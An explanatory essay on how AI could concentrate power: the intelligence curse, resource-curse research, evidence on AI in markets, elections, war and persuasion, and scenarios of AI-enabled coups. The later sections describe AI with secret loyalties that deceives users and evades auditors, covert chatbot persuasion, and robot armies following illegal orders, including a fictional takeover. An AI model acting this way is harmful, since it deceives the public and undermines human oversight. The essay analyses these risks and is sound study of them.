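In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for the habit of passing the problem from one system to another. He finds it common among people who study only one of these systems. They trust another system to fix the problem, without noticing that it also needs people less and less.

The argument shows how things could go wrong, but does less to show how likely that is. The same connections could also work in people's favour, for example if a healthy democracy taxed AI companies before they gained much political influence. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad). He thinks AI might also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

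### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) warn that AI could remove governments' and companies' selfish reasons to look after ordinary people. They call this loss the intelligence curse.

Suppose a government taxes all output at 30% and is deciding whether to spend 10 on schooling. While people do the work, the schooling raises output by 50, so revenue rises by 15 and the government gains 5. Even a ruler who didn't care about children would pay for it. If AI does most of the work, the same schooling might raise output by only 10. Revenue would then rise by 3, and the government would lose 7.

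| Rise in output | Extra tax revenue | Government's gain after spending 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 33.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | –4 |
| 10 | 3 | –7 |

If the schooling raises output by 20, twice what it costs, the country as a whole is better off. But the government still loses 4, so it would keep funding the schooling only to win votes or out of goodwill.

Governments might still spend money on people whose work they no longer needed. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and everyone else expects to be old one day. AI could also make such spending easier to afford. If it multiplied output and tax revenue by ten, the same school bill would take up a tenth of the share of the budget it takes now. Schools might well stay open, but the government's need for their pupils' future taxes would no longer guarantee it.

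Companies have a similar incentive. Drago and Laine note that Silicon Valley technology firms gave their staff free meals and laundry because skilled workers were hard to find. They then imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work slightly better for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, most firms would first hire fewer beginners, then cut increasingly senior staff as the systems improved, until a few companies had no employees left. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement, and they acknowledge that regulation, unions, skeptical managers and inertia could slow it down.

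The series is named after the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals do worse than their neighbours. Economists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from such resources instead of from taxing its citizens. Drago and Laine think AI could turn ordinary countries into something similar, since governments would get their money from a few very profitable companies. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

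AI is only partly like oil, though. An oilfield stays valuable for decades with little innovation, while an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose customers to rivals. Strong competition could pass much of the benefit of AI to customers as lower prices, leaving less profit to fund a government.

### What oil money did to governments

Researchers have published hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether natural resources harm a country's politics (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). In an earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries.

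In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add revolts to selectorate theory. A ruler who fears a revolt can try to buy people off with public goods, and can also restrict the press and public meetings, which people need in order to organise. But people use the same freedoms to do business, so restricting them makes the economy less productive. This reduces the revenue of a ruler who relies on taxes, but has little effect on one who relies on oil or foreign aid.

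To test this, they combined records of when national leaders took and left office with an index of how large a coalition each leader needed. Among leaders with small coalitions, additional non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP was associated with about half the risk of losing power, and oil exports worth 10% of GDP with about a 20% lower risk. In countries with large coalitions, such income made no detectable difference to the leader's risk of losing power. However, the oil result was no longer statistically significant when they added foreign aid to the analysis.

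These are also correlations, and dependence on oil may not be what causes bad government. A country might depend on oil because a bad government has prevented other industries from growing, or something in its history might have produced both. Haber and Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that most earlier studies covered too few years and could not separate the effect of oil from lasting differences between countries. Using data going back to 1800, they concluded that there was no resource curse.

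Using the same data and models, Andersen and Ross found in *The big oil change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries taking control of their oil income during the 1970s, when many of them nationalised the industry. If they are right, who gets the money matters more than having oil in the ground. If the same is true of AI, a government that collected most of the profits from AI itself would look more like an oil state than one whose citizens received them directly as shareholders.

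Oil money doesn't determine how a ruler treats people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries each ruled by one man for decades from the 1970s. Each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

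Eibl and Hertog think fear of revolt helps explain why some oil monarchies, especially Oman, built welfare states. This does not reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and they expect AI to help states spot nearly every major threat early. Oil states also show that rulers who can afford good services don't always provide them. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have paid for them but didn't, and a government made rich by AI might not either.

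Norway is the best-known exception. It invests its oil income in a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. Drago and Laine credit good government, but they also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who is cautious about whether other countries could copy Norway. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil. They also cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries already fairly democratic did not.

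Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when a country's tax revenue starts to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That seems a poor test, because by their own figures Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, yet life in the two countries is very different. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* made the related complaint that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain the gap between them.

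Still, oil has probably been an easier test than AI would be. Norwegians kept doing most of their country's other work, paying tax on it and serving in the army. If AI took over that work as well, even a good democracy would be in a position no oil state has yet faced.

### Ways people might keep their influence

People might remain useful, because when machines take over part of a job, the rest of it can become more valuable. Wages may therefore rise for a while even as automation spreads. After that, wages depend on whether some tasks can never be automated. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled several possibilities. In one, AI eventually does every task, and wages collapse shortly before it reaches that point. In another, which Drago and Laine also mention, automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply before recovering.

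Some work, such as teaching young children, might also stay human because customers want a person to do it. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school. This is a fair point about public funding, though parents with money from other sources could pay the teachers themselves. A bigger problem is that leverage protects most people only if it is widespread. If an economy still needed 2% of its workers, they could demand a great deal, but the other 98% would gain nothing unless the 2% chose to bargain for them.

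Votes and legal rights don't depend on having a job. One reason to trust them is the finding that oil income makes no detectable difference to leaders in large-coalition countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes could remain but lose their effect, much as the British king still signs laws he has no real say in. But earlier kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side beheaded one in 1649 after a civil war, and another fled the country in 1688. Voters might also notice and resist, but they would need some means of doing so.

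In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. They could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax these at more than 50% and give the money to humans. He sees no competitive pressure for firms to let AIs own property, because a person can stay competitive by letting an AI run a business and keeping the profits.

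This seems a good answer to the claim that everybody would lose economic power. It is much weaker for most people, since Davidson himself says that only a small fraction own significant capital. Owners also need a government that protects their property. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but somebody who lived entirely on investments might have no way to recover. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

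Laine raised another concern in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. By capital he means factories and data centres as well as money. He worries less about inequality between people than about a society that stops changing because those who already have power become more effective and harder to displace. Giving everyone some shares would help with poverty, but it might not help outsiders challenge the people in charge.

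Davidson also expects institutions to respond in time. A slow loss of influence would give people years to understand it, and they would have capable AI to help them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could probably coordinate, and they would have strong selfish reasons to avoid losing control. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate comes from rough notes, but nobody else has offered a much better one.

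Much of Davidson's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether the people at the top would also lose power. He accepts that the same process could take power from most people and leave it with a few owners, executives and officials, without any of them plotting to seize it. For everyone else, the result might feel much the same as if those few had lost power as well.

Having time to respond may also help less than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rules to protect human influence would often mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. Acemoglu and Robinson's model also suggests that people can win concessions while others still need or fear them, but that a promise that is easy to break may not outlast that need. Protections would therefore have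 to be hard to reverse, and people would do best to secure them while they still have jobs and can strike. Shares that people own outright would probably be harder to take away than a yearly payment from the government, though owners would still need courts willing to defend their property rights.

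## How much power AI has given companies and states so far

Most firms still need their staff, and most governments still need soldiers and clerks, so nobody has yet seen how a ruler would behave without these people. But companies, armies, police forces and political campaigns have used AI for years, and there is some evidence about who has gained from it. This section sorts that evidence by Michael Mann's four kinds of power. The quality of the evidence varies a lot, partly because researchers can run large experiments on persuasion, while much of what happens in a war stays secret.

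### Economic power

Training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, whose combined capacity the industry calls compute. Few companies make these chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia, an American chip designer, had 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

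These shares are rough because Epoch AI converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s using its maximum speed, which can differ from its speed in real use. Epoch AI also can't identify the exact owners of a significant minority of the chips. Stead and Hobbs give a higher figure, more than two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. If Epoch AI's total is right, that would leave less than 5% for Meta and Oracle together, which seems too little for two such large buyers. The estimates may refer to different dates, but in both, a handful of firms own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also lead in cloud computing, where customers rent machines instead of buying them. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that the three received a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

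The companies that own the most chips don't always have the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which compete with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. Most AI compute probably still goes to other users, but Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. A cloud company could try to dictate terms to a developer that rents from it, but it would risk losing a very large customer to a competitor.

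The five big owners have promised to spend far more. By late October 2026 they had committed over $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These commitments could also weaken the companies if demand for AI falls short of expectations. Construction has already pushed Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in.

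No company is close to being able to buy up the economy. Amazon and Walmart, the largest by revenue, each take in roughly $700 billion a year, or about 0.6% of world output. Even that overstates their size, because revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers. A firm can still have power out of proportion to its revenue if it controls something that everybody else needs, as TSMC does.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that these companies had used AI to entrench themselves, but that their power was "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Part of its argument, that nobody had found a profitable use for AI, looks weaker now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown quickly, though the size of the companies' spending commitments suggests they are still taking a large risk.

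Employers would gain another kind of power if AI let them do without staff. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), reported a smaller gap, using payroll records for millions of American workers. They compared workers within the same firm so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. Still, a firm might cut junior programmers for reasons other than AI, such as having hired too many or moved the work abroad.

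Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible. AI could still be making it harder for young people to start out in a few occupations, while most employers need their staff as much as ever. Beginners had little leverage to lose, because employers could replace them fairly easily even before AI.

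### Political power

The best-known study of AI and political control, *AI-tocracy* (2023), is about facial recognition in China in the 2010s, before today's AI models. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

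It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because governments buy it where they expect unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make the cameras look useless, or even like a cause of protest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside local governments' control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

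The firms that won these contracts also benefited, going on to produce more software for both the government and commercial customers. The researchers concluded that AI and an autocratic government could strengthen each other, since the government's spending on control helped its AI industry improve.

The study's protest counts come from news reports, which is a weakness because a local government that became better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have become better at preventing them. Local governments that bought a lot of facial recognition technology may also have tightened policing in other ways.

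Later evidence is mixed. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find this pattern in AI imports from the United States. Within China, surveillance has not ended protest. Crowds in several cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the police also tracked down many of the protesters. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 27% more protests in China in the third quarter of 2024 than a year before. Many were about unpaid wages or unfinished homes, complaints that officials may tolerate more readily than a challenge to the Communist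 Party.

AI companies in democracies have tried to gain political influence by more traditional means. OpenAI increased its spending on US federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, MIT Technology Review reported. The industry then spent much more on the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

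Two rival networks did most of this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. By April it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in fundraising, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

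AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it wanted despite spending less, but it may not have gained a friendlier member of Congress.

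After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records a week before the election and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone on contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

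White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of them. However, cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, and we can infer little about AI from their defeats. The AI groups also disagreed with each other. In one Colorado district, the Public First network spent $600,000 opposing a Republican incumbent, who lost.

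These results don't show that the money had no effect. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly in general, and Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that Democrats won control of Congress. We can't observe how the same candidates would have done without the money. A high success rate wouldn't have proved much either. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White showed that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake could advertise a 92% success rate because it backed favourites. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

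Super PACs can also influence politicians without changing who wins. White thinks that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear that it would spend against them, and that its losses have reduced this fear. The same could be true of the AI industry. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

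### Military power

AI may already have reduced the number of people an army needs to choose what to attack. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage using software. Thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in it, and in 2018 their protest led Google to decide not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. Maven has since become a much broader system, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets.

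Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an American army corps using Maven had matched the targeting performance of a unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison relies largely on exercises rather than combat, and it leaves out the pilots, mechanics and others needed to carry out a strike. Still, it is a striking example of an institution doing the same work with far fewer people, which leaves fewer who might object to an order.

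The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many targets in advance and worked on many at once, so each strike may have taken longer than that to approve.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, planners without AI might have made the same mistake, though they might have had more time to notice it. If officers trusted a recommendation they would otherwise have questioned, the software contributed even if it worked as its designers intended. The Pentagon had not released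 its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can say with confidence how large a part AI played.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has had a public dispute with the Pentagon, but if Amodei didn't know how the military was using Claude, the company could hardly have restrained the military in this case. A human who makes the final decision is a weak check if that person lacks the time or independent information to disagree.

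### Ideological power

The evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

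The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online and the best performers from a persuasion tournament. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising company. The researchers paid most of them well and offered prizes of up to £1,000. All of them moved opinion, but the AI systems moved it further:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
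|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made an AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and whether the claims were true made little difference. People were also bad at noticing which persuaders had lied to them or misinformed them.

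In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may not resemble a real decision to donate.

Most of the effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

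A campaign could repeat a persuasive chatbot conversation only if people were willing to have it again. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion in conditions closer to normal chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of these groups then each had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

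The covert chatbot could only influence people when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't talk to a chatbot about that very often. Political campaigns have the same problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But voters see advertisements whether they want to or not, while they can ignore a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one midterm campaign that used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied.

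Tadepalli argues that there is no sign of powerful AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it from Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. His evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct. OpenAI described five operations in its first report on covert campaigns that used its models, and none had gained much of an audience. However, OpenAI could only report the operations it caught, and successful ones might be harder to find.

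Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could also concentrate power in the companies that build it. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, these companies could decide which positions the models will argue for. The eight-week experiment gives some idea of what one company could do by secretly tilting its chatbot. A shift of 1 point among many millions of users might matter in a close referendum, though a small change of opinion on one policy would not necessarily change how people vote. The company would also have to hide the tilt from journalists and researchers who test chatbots, and from its own employees. None of these experiments tests what a company could achieve by controlling which news and posts people see.

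### Whether the checks have held

Some companies and governments can now do things that ten years ago they couldn't do, or could do only with many more people. The evidence is mixed on whether anyone can still stop them. American voters rejected most of the candidates the AI industry backed in close races, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026. Courts found that Google had illegal monopolies in search and advertising. But the judge in the search case declined to break up the company, and another judge ruled in favour of Meta in a separate monopoly case.

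Checks on governments look weaker in these examples. Chinese residents could not vote out the officials who bought the cameras. In the Minab case, the American public was still waiting for the Pentagon's account nine months after the war began. But autocracies put down protests and armies kept quiet about their mistakes long before AI. Showing that AI made either problem worse would require comparing these cases with similar earlier ones.

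The evidence also comes from a period when companies and governments still depended on large numbers of people. Google gave up its part in Maven because its engineers objected and it needed them. A company with far fewer engineers could have kept the contract, and it is too early to know whether voters and courts would have intervened.

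## How a small group could seize power with AI and keep it

Overthrowing a government requires soldiers who obey, officials who keep working and a public that mostly stays at home. If AI systems could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs, a coup might need only a few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out how this could happen, even in an established democracy. It is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

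### Why coups are hard today

The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the country's leader. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center has recorded 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Slightly more than half of the attempts succeeded, even though plotters often start with only a small part of the army.

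In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh says he thinks a coup is more like a coordination game, in which everybody wants to do what everybody else is doing, than like a battle or an election. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most officers don't want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so their choice depends on who they think will win.

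Suppose an officer wants the government to survive a coup. Backing the government is worth 10 to him if it wins, backing the plotters is worth 8 if they win, and backing the losers is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup has a 60% chance of success, joining it is worth 4.8 on average and opposing it is worth 4, so he joins even though he hopes it will fail. He would make the same choice if he put the chance anywhere above about 56%.

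Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. Some have done this by seizing the main radio station, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Singh's book. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) compares the tactic to convincing a wavering politician that everyone else has already decided how to vote. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how a tenth of an army can prevail this way over an opposing majority. The majority could stop the coup if its members knew they were a majority, but speaking up first is dangerous.

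Controlling the news isn't always enough for a coup to succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points out that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and still failed. She also notes that a 1967 coup in Ghana collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty can matter more than messaging. Perhaps people believe a coup will succeed mainly when they already dislike the government. Whether messaging or loyalty matters more, the plotters need many people to go along with them.

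The plotters also have to keep their plan secret before they can announce anything. If each plotter has a 10% chance of exposing it, by confessing or being careless, a plot of three people has about a 73% chance of staying secret (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a plot of 20 has only about a 12% chance.

| People in the plot | Stays secret if each has a 10% chance of exposing it | Stays secret if each has a 2% chance |
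|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |

The calculation treats the risks as independent, which they aren't. One arrest can lead the police to everybody else, and people are less likely to inform on their friends. But even 100 very reliable plotters can't easily keep a secret, so an AI that reduced the number to three would make the secret much easier to keep.

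The AI might expose the plot too. A thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so together they would add about as much risk of exposure as one more plotter. If that model would report an attempted coup, the plotters would have almost no chance of keeping the plot secret.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce is openly built to obey one leader or a small group. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

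In this scenario, nobody had to be planning a coup when the army bought the robots. The head of state could have wanted obedient soldiers for ordinary reasons, and could argue that soldiers have always followed the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control over the army, but he wasn't confident that its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president. It is also hard to specify how such robots should behave. For example, someone has to decide in advance whose judgment the robots will follow if a court and the president disagree about whether an order is legal.

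An AI with a secret loyalty is harder to object to because nobody knows whom it really serves. In 2025, developers could train an AI to deceive its users about its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and his colleagues, in their report that year, expected it to become more sophisticated. Detection methods should improve too, so the outcome may depend on whether auditors have AI as good as that of the company they are auditing.

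Exclusive access means a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. This could happen because fewer companies can afford to develop the best models, because one company pulls far ahead, or because a government merges the leading projects into one. It could also happen inside a company. Researchers currently need access to powerful models to do their jobs, but if AI took over the research, a handful of executives might be the only people still using the strongest systems. They could then get help with law, propaganda, hacking or political strategy that no opponent could match.

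AI could give a small group more labor than all the world's workers provide. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. People work about a fifth of the hours in a year, while the copies would run nonstop, so they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people, compared with a world workforce of fewer than 4 billion.

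The estimate assumes that by 2030 an AI will need no more computation than a human brain does for the same thinking, and nobody knows whether that will be true. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much, the project would still have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 million workers, more than the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

The project would also need the chips. A common middle estimate is that the brain performs about a million billion operations per second, roughly as many as one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which by that measure could run about as many copies. Five more years of growth at OpenAI's recent rate would bring that to about 2 billion. But such growth would be extremely expensive, and the project would need some of its chips for research. So the lower end of the range looks possible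 but optimistic, and the upper end looks unlikely by 2030.

### How they combine, and who could use them

A fictional scenario in the report involves all three developments. In 2030 the US government puts all advanced AI development into one project and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Afraid that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him, and no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. The army then adopts drones and tanks that run on the secretly loyal systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

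Reeves starts with AI systems that openly obey him inside his own project, where few people can object, and uses them to make AI systems elsewhere secretly loyal to him. His exclusive access to advanced AI keeps others from catching him. Secret loyalty could also create exclusive access, since an AI that secretly favoured one person could give everyone else worse help and misleading advice.

A real plotter might need less. Davidson thinks a head of state could succeed with openly loyal military AI alone, because the strategy is obvious once the robots obey. He is less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government. He suggests that a plotter would most likely use that access to find a way to get loyal AI into them.

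Davidson argues that a plotter could seize power with only 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. In Singh's game, human soldiers can hesitate, listen to the radio and wonder what their comrades will do. Replacing them with robots would remove most of the players, because what a robot does depends on whose orders its developers trained it to follow.

According to the report, heads of state, leaders of AI projects and military officials are best placed to attempt a coup. A head of state already has legal authority over the armed forces, so may not need secrecy. Senior officers directly command some forces and might have access to powerful hacking tools that the government keeps from everyone else.

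Company executives would know the most about the AI but would start without an army. Davidson calls a corporate coup more speculative because it has few precedents. The best known are from the "banana republics", poor countries where an American fruit company helped arrange a military coup. He knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to seize power. Arms makers don't have soldiers, and a country usually buys from several of them, so they would have to conspire with their competitors. A company that supplied the AI for all of an army's robots would need neither human soldiers nor its competitors' help.

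A company could also seize power without ever selling anything to the army. In another of the report's scenarios, a company automates its staff's work, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge stock of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, its chief executive converts the factories to make weapons. This would require much better robots than exist today and a government that ignored the company until it was too late.

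### Rivals, people in power and the record of democracies

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Over 90% took place under undemocratic governments, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counted 29 coups and attempts after 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' human development ranking. More recent cases are similar, including the 2025 military takeovers in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau reported in allAfrica's *Coups in Africa*. Economic growth does not guarantee safety. Thailand has grown quickly and still had around 20 coups since 1932, though it has never been a stable democracy for long.

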